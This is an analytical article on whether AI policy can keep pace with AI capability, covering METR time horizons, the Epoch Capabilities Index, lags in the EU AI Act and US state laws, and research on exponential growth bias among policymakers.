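# Can policy keep pace with AI? Slow government response, crises, the pandemic comparison and vague proposals

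## Policy, AI capability and how each is measured

AI policy is the rules, standards, promises and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the long-standing worry that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. The mismatch is unusually clear in AI, where leading companies now replace their best models every few months, while a major law usually takes years to write and enforce. The worry became a public dispute in 2026, when AI agents caused several hacking incidents and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

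### Frontier models and automated AI research

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and work through a chemistry problem, whereas older systems did one job each. Few companies can afford to build one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, are months behind. These companies increasingly run their models as agents, which use tools such as a command line and a web browser to work towards a goal without a person approving each step.

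Automated AI research is the use of agents that matters most for the speed of everything else. In it, AI systems develop further AI systems with little or no human involvement. If it arrived in full, better models would speed up the research that produces better models, a loop the field calls recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks alone. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run (the long computation that produces a model), 35% at launching one, and 25% at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. In OpenAI's view, people remain central to the work.

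### The time horizon

The most quoted measure of AI progress is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

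According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, a human specialist would need about 8 hours to rewrite a slow Python program so that a graphics chip does the heavy computation. A model that succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human that long has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours. The model may finish far sooner, because the hours measure the task's difficulty rather than the model's running time.

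No single task settles the figure, of course. METR's current suite has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score each one. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to the model six times and fits a curve to the results, a method it sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a task takes a human *t* minutes, the model's chance of success is

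*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. Set *t* equal to *h* and *p* comes out at one half. The curve is a good deal smoother than the behaviour underneath it. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the remainder.

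In a table published in January, METR (2026) put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

The horizon's measured doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The January table gives 131 days, a little over four months, when counting from 2023, and 89 days when counting from 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.3 at the first rate, 7 at the second and 17 at the third.

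The 89-day figure deserves the least weight of the three because it covers the shortest period and depends heavily on the newest models, whose horizons METR is least certain about. It also predates the correction of a modelling mistake, which METR (2026) reported in March. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so recent growth is slightly slower than the January table implied.

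METR also warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, and METR is running out of them. The Mythos figure is therefore only a lower bound and cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. Even before Mythos, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, as Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is becoming more difficult as the models improve.

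Outside checks of METR's time horizons have found the growth rate more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human completion times as uncertain, because some rest on very few attempts and others are guesses for tasks no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so some of the early growth in horizons took little improvement in capability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

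Horizons are a limited measure of how well AI can do actual work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that success half the time is a poor standard for anything a person has to rely on, and that the tasks cover little besides software. He is right on both counts, and METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview drops to about 4 hours.

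In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI to calculate that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He puts the benchmark-based estimates at 33 and 41 times those lengths. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a competent person new to the project, while someone who knows the code well may work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the benchmark estimates from a different index rather than using METR measurements. His finding is still a good reason not to read "16 hours" as two days of an employee's work.

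### The Epoch index

Naam extrapolated from the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into a single scale. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. GPT-4 sits at about 126. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered at 166, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October 2026 it shared the top spot with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

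The index also shows how quickly leading models are overtaken. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model in August 2025. Less than a year later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157, well above GPT-5 but still about five points below the leader.

On this measure, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the pace at about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before. So the pace increased once, in 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering, and the best public models have kept roughly to that pace since.

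The Epoch index rises in a straight line while METR's time horizon grows exponentially, mostly because they use different units. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is almost exactly METR's 131 days. People who call AI progress steady and people who call it explosive may therefore be describing the same models. The match is based on models that METR could still measure, and it may not hold beyond them.

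The index hides differences between skills because it averages them into one number. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, and the best evidence of a new acceleration comes from inside a company. METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and estimated that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, with human researchers still in control.

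It is hard to say how reliable that finding is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam argues that much of the gain was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain a good part of it. Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That seems inconsistent with a 1.9-fold gain in pace, even allowing for how new the model was, and self-reports of this kind are probably too high.

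### Kinds of policy, from quick to slow

"Policy" covers instruments that differ in who makes them, how long they take and whether they are binding. The table lists them roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitment | The company itself | Not by itself; the company can rewrite it |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, or government institutes | Only once a law, regulator or customer requires it |
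| Executive order | The US president | Binds federal agencies; reaches companies only through powers the president already holds in law |
| Agency rule | A regulator, using a power that a statute grants | Yes, though courts can strike it down |
| Statute | A legislature | Yes |
| Treaty | National governments | Binds the states that ratify it; companies feel it mostly through national law |

This ordering is approximate. A president can sign an order in a day, while a formal standard can take years, and the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the standards meant to support the European Union's AI Act. The general pattern still holds, but measures that a government or company can take quickly are usually also quick to undo, whether by it or by its successor. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day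 back in office in January 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a safety framework stating which precautions they will take as their models grow more capable, and each has revised its framework more than once.

The slower policy instruments are slow because more people can block them. A US agency normally has to publish a draft rule, invite public comments and answer the important ones before the rule takes effect. For a federal statute, both houses of Congress must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or two-thirds of each house must vote to override a veto. A treaty needs agreement between governments and then, in the United States, the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

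Policy instruments also build on one another. A statute can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still writes its own framework, but the state can now penalise a company that doesn't follow it.

### The government bodies involved

In the United States, both Congress and state legislatures can write binding law on AI. A state's law applies only within that state, but a developer that sells nationwide has to comply with it or stop doing business there, so one large state can set terms for many companies. California matters most because it has a huge market and the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption.

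The European Commission is the executive arm of the European Union. It drafts EU laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments then amend and adopt. It also enforces some of them. Under the AI Act, for example, its AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU.

Two other bodies test models and advise governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps to write standards. The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology department, does similar work and developed Inspect, the open-source software that METR now uses to run its time-horizon tests. Both governments set up these bodies to test models rather than regulate them, so if they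 find a dangerous capability in a new model, they have to rely on the developer or another part of government to act on it.

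## What keeping pace means and how far policy lags

The complaint that law trails technology is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control": while a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. Once the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's main example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee leaded petrol or air pollution. Decades later these problems were obvious, but too much else had come to depend on the car as it was.

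Collingridge thought that forecasting a young technology's effects was hopeless, so he advised making decisions that are cheap to reverse. Croy likes the advice better than the reasoning. Reversibility costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. Some new technologies are also easier to forecast than others. The electric car of 1990 was new, yet its effects were far easier to predict than those of the petrol car in 1908. AI in 2026 is somewhere between the two. The trend lines of METR and Epoch AI give a rough idea of what next year's models will be able to do, but a much weaker idea of what people will do with them.

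Collingridge's dilemma would arise even with a slow-changing technology, whereas the pacing problem concerns how fast technology changes relative to government's response. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that this gap is widening because science and technology have sped up while legislatures, agencies and courts react more slowly than they did a few decades ago. Andrew Askland, who wrote the book's introduction, adds that a regulation often addresses a "snapshot" of a technology that has already changed.

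Some of these mismatches have little to do with speed. In one of Marchant's examples, Congress tied clean-up requirements in American air pollution law to a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard. Enforcing the requirements as written after a revision would have been absurd, a problem that better drafting would have prevented.

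The difference in speed is harder to dispute with AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, contrasts AI's month-to-month improvement with the years that a major law takes. It adds that evidence about harm also arrives slowly. Even a parliament that could legislate quickly might therefore not know what the law should say.

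*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other experts in two rounds in mid-2024. In the first round, 81% of the 22 respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. The survey measured opinion, and its panel included almost nobody from industry. One panel member pointed out that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed.

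### Four meanings of "keeping pace"

The survey question left open what keeping up would look like. It could mean any of these:

- The text of the rule fits current systems, so a lawyer can tell whether and how it applies to them.
- The government knows what current systems can do.
- An authority can enforce the rule before serious harm happens.
- The government can act within one doubling time, which for METR's time horizon is roughly four months.

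A government can pass one of these tests and fail another. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) dates from 2016 and is technology-neutral, meaning it regulates what organisations do with personal data whatever tool they use. It therefore covered ChatGPT without amendment when OpenAI released it in November 2022, but enforcement was patchy. Ojanen and colleagues describe large language models such as ChatGPT as hardly compatible with the GDPR, and they criticise the authorities' inaction.

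On 30 March 2023, exactly four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI restored the service there in late April, after adding privacy notices and user controls. So a regulator with a broad, seven-year-old law acted within about one doubling time, at least on data protection.

The AI Act started with the opposite fault. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people use them for, such as screening job applicants, and a model with no particular use fitted badly into that scheme. EU legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models before they finished the Act. The slowness helped here, because an AI Act completed within a year would have contained little that applied to ChatGPT. But the rules may not fit for long, because some duties depend on how much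 computing power a developer used in training, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers.

The UK AI Security Institute can learn what models can do, but it lacks the power to respond. Even that knowledge depends on developers' cooperation, and one of the experts surveyed in 2024 complained that developers had not given Britain the early access for testing that they had promised. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so a government that tests only public models is testing an older generation. New transparency and incident-reporting rules in several countries should help, but they are too recent to tell how much.

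Governments can move very quickly when they are buying AI. *The 30-Day problem* describes a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that requires the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which is about a quarter of a doubling time. This is a target, and meeting it would show only that the government can install new models quickly. Enow, a public policy student at Oxford who wrote the paper, argues that slow deliberation often reveals risks that a rushed deployment would miss. The AI Act's late additions support her argument, although the same negotiations left Europe without a working AI law for years.

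### Where the time goes

Policy lag is the time from a new capability or harm to an enforced rule that deals with it. It has four parts:

- Recognition lasts until officials accept that there is a problem.
- Decision lasts until the law or order is final.
- Implementation lasts until its duties apply, and gives companies time to prepare and agencies time to write guidance.
- Enforcement lasts until an authority can penalise a breach and is willing to do it.

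The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until a little over 63 months after it proposed the Act, and 60% of that time was spent deciding on the law. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and the presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June 2024, almost 38 months later. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began after another 14 months, on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

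That total overstates how long the response to ChatGPT took, because ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal. Counting from ChatGPT's release gives 44 months. The total also leaves out the time enforcement takes once the power to fine begins. The Commission still has to investigate a company, hear its defence and reach a decision, and the company can then go to court.

When a lag ends therefore depends partly on how it is defined. Liu (2026), writing about AI in robots in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, considers the lag over when a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or gets money or other material help to the people affected. A public statement or an early consultation doesn't count. This is a sensible minimum, because governments produce a great many statements about AI. It is still looser than the definition used here, under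 which a formal review would not end the lag.

Liu also divides the delay differently, into an observational lag until a government can see what is happening, an institutional lag until it responds, and a distributive lag until support reaches workers or regions that lose out. A count that ends with enforcement leaves out this last delay, which may be the one that matters to anyone who has lost a job to a machine. Liu also points out that a government can respond quickly to everything it sees while seeing only a small share of what companies have deployed. This applies well beyond robots, and it means that a short measured lag may just reflect poor reporting.

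American states have been faster than the EU. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction. That somewhat understates the time California needed, because the legislature had begun work in February 2024 on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that September. Counting from February 2024, the state needed 23 months to get a frontier AI safety law into effect.

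### Counting the doublings

A delay of a year matters more when the technology is changing quickly. One way to express this is to divide the lag by the doubling time:

*n* = *L* / *D*

Here *L* is the lag, *D* is the doubling time in the same units, and *n* is the number of doublings during the lag. The quantity that doubles, in this case METR's time horizon, grows by a factor of 2^*n*. Three doublings multiply it by 8, and six multiply it by 64.

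The table applies this to the wait between signature and when a duty or power begins. It assumes a doubling time of four months, close to the 131 days METR found when counting from 2023.

| Law | Signed | Duty or power begins | Wait | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months | 0.8 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 12 months | 3 |
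| Illinois SB 315, audits | 6 July 2026 | 2028 | 18 months | 4.5 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 26 months | 6.4 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 42 months | 10.4 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 50 months | 12.4 |

Only SB 53 took effect within one doubling time of being signed. This was possible partly because several large developers already had the safety frameworks it requires. New York took longer at each step. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later after negotiating changes. The law will take effect more than 18 months after the legislature's vote.

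In Illinois, the time horizon would double 4.5 times between the law's signing and the start of audits, making it about 22 times as long. That factor depends heavily on the doubling time. With METR's original figure of seven months, the horizon would double 2.6 times over the same period, about a sixfold increase. With its 89-day figure, the horizon would double 6.1 times, a nearly seventyfold increase. Any statement that a law is "*n* doublings behind" should therefore include the doubling time used, preferably with a range.

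The periods in the table's two high-risk rows are longer than the EU first intended. One row covers uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring and credit scoring. The other covers AI in products that already need a safety check, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved them to the dates in the table. Liu gives the same dates from the consolidated text. The change added 16 months for the listed uses (four doublings at the four-month rate) and 12 months for the products (three doublings).

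The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. The EU took eight months to postpone the duties, after taking more than three years to create them. Postponing a date is much simpler to legislate, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everyone involved. But the Omnibus shows that the EU's procedures allow a binding change within about two doublings.

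The same calculation doesn't work from the AI Act's proposal in April 2021, because no single doubling time is valid for the whole period. The Commission's enforcement powers began 1,929 days after the proposal. A doubling time of seven months gives 9 doublings over that period, or growth by a factor of about 500. A doubling time of 89 days gives nearly 22 doublings, or a factor of more than 3 million. Both doubling times come from METR, and they differ because progress sped up along the way. The 89-day rate is based on models released since 2024, so it can't be applied to 2021.

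A better method is to use each rate only for the years it covers. The 1,309 days from the start of 2023 to August 2026 make 10 doublings at 131 days each. The 20 months before that add at most another 3 at the seven-month rate, and probably fewer, because the seven-month average includes some of the later, faster years. The total is around 12 or 13 doublings. This assumes that the trend held through the summer of 2026, when METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. The figures for 2027 and 2028 are projections.

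### Is capability the right clock?

The simplest objection to counting doublings is that a model with twice the time horizon isn't twice as dangerous. The horizon is measured mostly on software tasks, while risk depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has and what it connects to. Capability tests are poor predictors of these factors. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores hardly changed.

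The objection is correct, so 4.5 doublings do not imply 22 times the danger. But risk can also rise faster than the doublings suggest. It can stay flat through several of them and then jump when a model crosses some practical threshold. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A small improvement in the models may have been enough to change that conclusion.

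The count measures how old a law's assumptions are. Legislators write a rule with certain systems in mind, relying on tests that researchers ran on those systems. After six doublings, the best model can complete tasks 64 times as long. The old evidence might still apply, but that much change is a reason to check.

Another objection is that good law doesn't need to keep up, because it can work without mentioning the latest AI model. Fraud is illegal whether the fraudster uses a letter or a language model, and negligence law has remained in use through many changes in technology. One expert in the survey by Ojanen and colleagues called the idea that regulation lags innovation an old argument that is "not universally true". In this expert's view, regulation sets out what a society values, and new technologies have to adapt to it.

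Broad wording helps with the first of the four tests, as it did in the GDPR, but does much less for the others. If the legislature hasn't decided what a general duty means for a new kind of system, regulators and courts have to, which moves part of the lag from decision to enforcement. Ordinary liability law, for example, already covers AI companies, but Bengio and colleagues report that it remains unclear how well it works for them. A harm can be hard to trace to a design choice, and responsibility may be spread across the developer of the model, the company that built an app on it, the business that deployed the app, and the user.

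The experts in the survey's second round seem to have reached much the same conclusion. Asked what would keep the AI Act from going out of date, 84% rated enforcement resources as important, compared with 78% for updates through implementing and delegated acts and 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI. Implementing and delegated acts let the Commission fill in or amend parts of a law without a full new one. Only 18 people answered, so the exact percentages mean little, but the order is plausible, since a general rule stays useful for as long as a competent authority keeps applying it to new cases.

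The most serious objection is that lag matters but people are measuring it against the wrong thing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, their adoption, and the slower changes that organisations make to use them well. A new model can arrive overnight, but hospitals and banks change only as fast as training, procurement and regulation allow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

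On this view, most of AI's effects on society depend on adoption, which gives governments far longer to act than METR's curve suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that headline figures for AI use can mislead. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but note that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If adoption sets the pace, a law that takes three years may be timely.

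Adoption has been quick by historical standards, though. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and find that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Adoption is very uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that asking a chatbot a question once a week is a much smaller change than reorganizing a hospital around AI.

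Adoption can also stay slow for years and then speed up. Liu expects this of robots. At first they will spread more slowly than the models that control them improve, because they need capital, safety certification and changes to the workplace. Once the robots are in place, a software update could give all of them a better model. Liu calls this only a possibility, since robots that run on general-purpose models are still mostly in laboratories and pilot projects. The same reasoning fits office software better, because a company that has already connected an AI model to its systems can often switch to the next one in an afternoon.

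The harder problem for the adoption view is that some harms need hardly any adoption. A criminal group can use a new model for hacking on the day it comes out, without waiting for anyone else to learn how. A developer may run a model internally for months before releasing it, and an accident during that period would happen before the model had any customers. For these harms, it is better to measure policy's pace against capability, because a single user or careless company with one model is enough to cause them.

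So how serious the EU's delays look depends on the type of harm. The high-risk duties cover AI in hiring, lending, medical devices and similar fields, where harm grows with use. The 16 months that the Omnibus added for hiring and lending probably matter less than four doublings would suggest, provided that employers and banks adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The duties on general-purpose models are partly meant to prevent large-scale misuse and loss of control, which a single model is enough to cause. The 26 months between signing the law and being able to enforce these duties are much harder to defend.

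## Why governments respond slowly to AI

Scholars, journalists and politicians have offered several explanations for why governments respond slowly to AI, and each implies a different remedy. A better chart of AI progress might speed up officials who underestimate how fast the technology is improving, but it probably won't help if a committee chair is holding up a bill. Most of the recent evidence comes from the United States, which has most of the leading developers but had no federal law on the safety of frontier models going into the November 2026 elections.

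### Misjudged growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it multiplies by a constant factor in each period. People often picture it adding a constant amount instead. Suppose a model's time horizon rises from one hour to two in four months. Someone who expects it to gain another hour every four months will predict 4 hours at the end of the first year and 7 at the end of the second. If the horizon keeps doubling, it will reach 8 hours and then 64. An official who makes this mistake will expect today's small problem to be only slightly larger when a law takes effect, and may see no reason to hurry.

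Psychologists describe the error with a formula that Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, trace to a 1975 paper by Wagenaar and Sagaria. Without a scaling factor that is usually close to 1, it is

*b*(*t*) = *κ*(1 + *ρ*)^(*βt*)

where *κ* is the starting value, *ρ* is the growth rate per period, and *b*(*t*) is the value a person expects after *t* periods. Someone with a *β* of 1 judges the growth correctly, and a lower *β* means that the person takes in only part of it. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978), the typical *β* from the earlier experiments is below 0.2. At 0.2, five doublings feel like one.

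The 1975 result is weaker than its fame suggests. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the first few yearly values of a series that grew about 2.7-fold each year, and asked for the value in the tenth year. Ninety per cent gave less than half of what exponential growth would produce. But the first few values don't determine the tenth, so a participant who expected the growth to slow down, as real growth eventually does, could have made a sensible forecast that the experimenters counted as a mistake.

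The bias also appears in experiments that state the growth rate, which rules out this defence. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, to imagine a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimate, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The correct answer is about a million, or ten doublings. The median answer was 15,000 in the group given the daily rate, equivalent to about four doublings, and 256,000 in the group given the doubling time, equivalent to about eight. The share of people who guessed too low was 90% in the first group and 67% in the second.

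When growth was slower, giving students the doubling time nearly removed the error. Cases doubled every eight days, or a little under four times in the month, and the correct answer was about 13,000. The median guess was 15,000 among students given the doubling time and 5,000 among those given the equivalent daily rate of 9%. This is mildly encouraging for AI policy, because METR already reports its trend as a doubling time. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about three doublings after its signing, and the students did fairly well over about that many. They did badly over ten or more, which is the number covered by the wait for the EU's high-risk duties.

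Schonger and Sele also asked students how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the disease so that cases doubled every eight days instead of every three. Most guessed far below the correct answer of about 985,000, even when the question was framed in doubling times. People who underestimate growth may also underestimate the value of slowing it. More than 80% of the students thought most other participants had guessed too low, so knowing about the bias did little to protect them from it.

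The way a chart is drawn also affects how well people predict exponential growth. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment from the Covid-19 pandemic, underestimated growth most when they saw it on an ordinary linear scale. Their predictions came close to the correct values when they saw it on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height.

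Correcting the bias can also change what people want the government to do. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020:

- In study 1, participants estimated the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%.
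- In study 2, some participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the true curve more closely than a control group's, and they were more supportive of social distancing.
- In study 3, everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Participants who worked it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one go. They were also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

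Both groups in study 3 knew the doubling time, so the improvement came from working through it. A minister who hears "it doubles every four months" may need to do the same. But the effect on policy views could be small. Lammers and colleagues report statistically significant increases in support (p = 0.019 and 0.024) but not the size of those increases, and the article gives no sample sizes.

None of these experiments concerned AI or tested serving politicians. Schonger and Sele describe their students, many of them in law or medicine, as people who might one day hold office. Unlike these students, ministers have advisers and can use a calculator. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example" of people misunderstanding exponential growth, but does not test this.

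The closest evidence is a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran in 2021. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that skilled forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on two difficult benchmarks, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts' predictions were even further off. These results show that AI surprised people, which gives some support to the general worry, but they don't show exponential growth bias, because benchmark scores stop at 100% and can't keep doubling. The forecasters may instead have failed to foresee a new training method.

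A low forecast is a mistake only if growth is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons up to November 2025 and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice the height it had reached when growth began to slow. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes that August, after the estimated slowdown began, so horizons should have levelled off below about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both went well past that in the first half of 2026, so this simple S-shaped curve now looks wrong.

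In their other model, which is harder to dismiss, capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in reasoning, and the second turning point falls in June 2026. By then METR's tasks had become too easy to show whether growth was slowing. Ge and colleagues accept that exponential growth may continue, but think it will require new breakthroughs.

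Exponential growth bias is real and can be very large over many doublings. It is reasonable to guess that it slows AI policy, but nobody has tested this properly.

### Missing knowledge

A government can't respond to a capability it doesn't know about. Developers see their models months before anyone else does, and they decide how much to tell outsiders. Even METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its published assessment of Anthropic.

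Legislators' unfamiliarity with AI may add to the problem. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told the news site Axios they had never or rarely used AI. They included Roger Wicker and James Risch, who chaired the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he didn't think he had ever used AI. He is now in line to chair that committee from January 2027 (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

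These interviews don't show how many of the 535 members of Congress and 50 governors don't use AI. The Axios reporters also found enthusiasts. Senator John Hickenlooper said he used AI "for everything", and Representative Don Beyer went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

Pallone replied through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the government should regulate it. He has a point, since most people who regulate aircraft can't fly one. But heroin's effects stay much the same, while AI changes so quickly that a legislator whose idea of it dates from 2023 will be badly wrong about what it can do now. Even so, an hour with a chatbot would teach a senator little about whether an unreleased model can break into a company's network.

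Unfamiliarity with AI may not slow regulation. One Republican senator told Axios that colleagues' lack of experience had contributed to a knee-jerk negative reaction to AI. If the senator is right, some lawmakers might regulate sooner because they are unfamiliar with AI.

Congress has also had knowledgeable members for years, so a lack of understanding can't be the whole explanation for its slow response. FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force* reported that in February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House set up a 24-member group to study AI and recommend policy. Beyer, already a graduate student in machine learning, was a member. More than two and a half years later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress could plausibly take only one action on AI before the elections, a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

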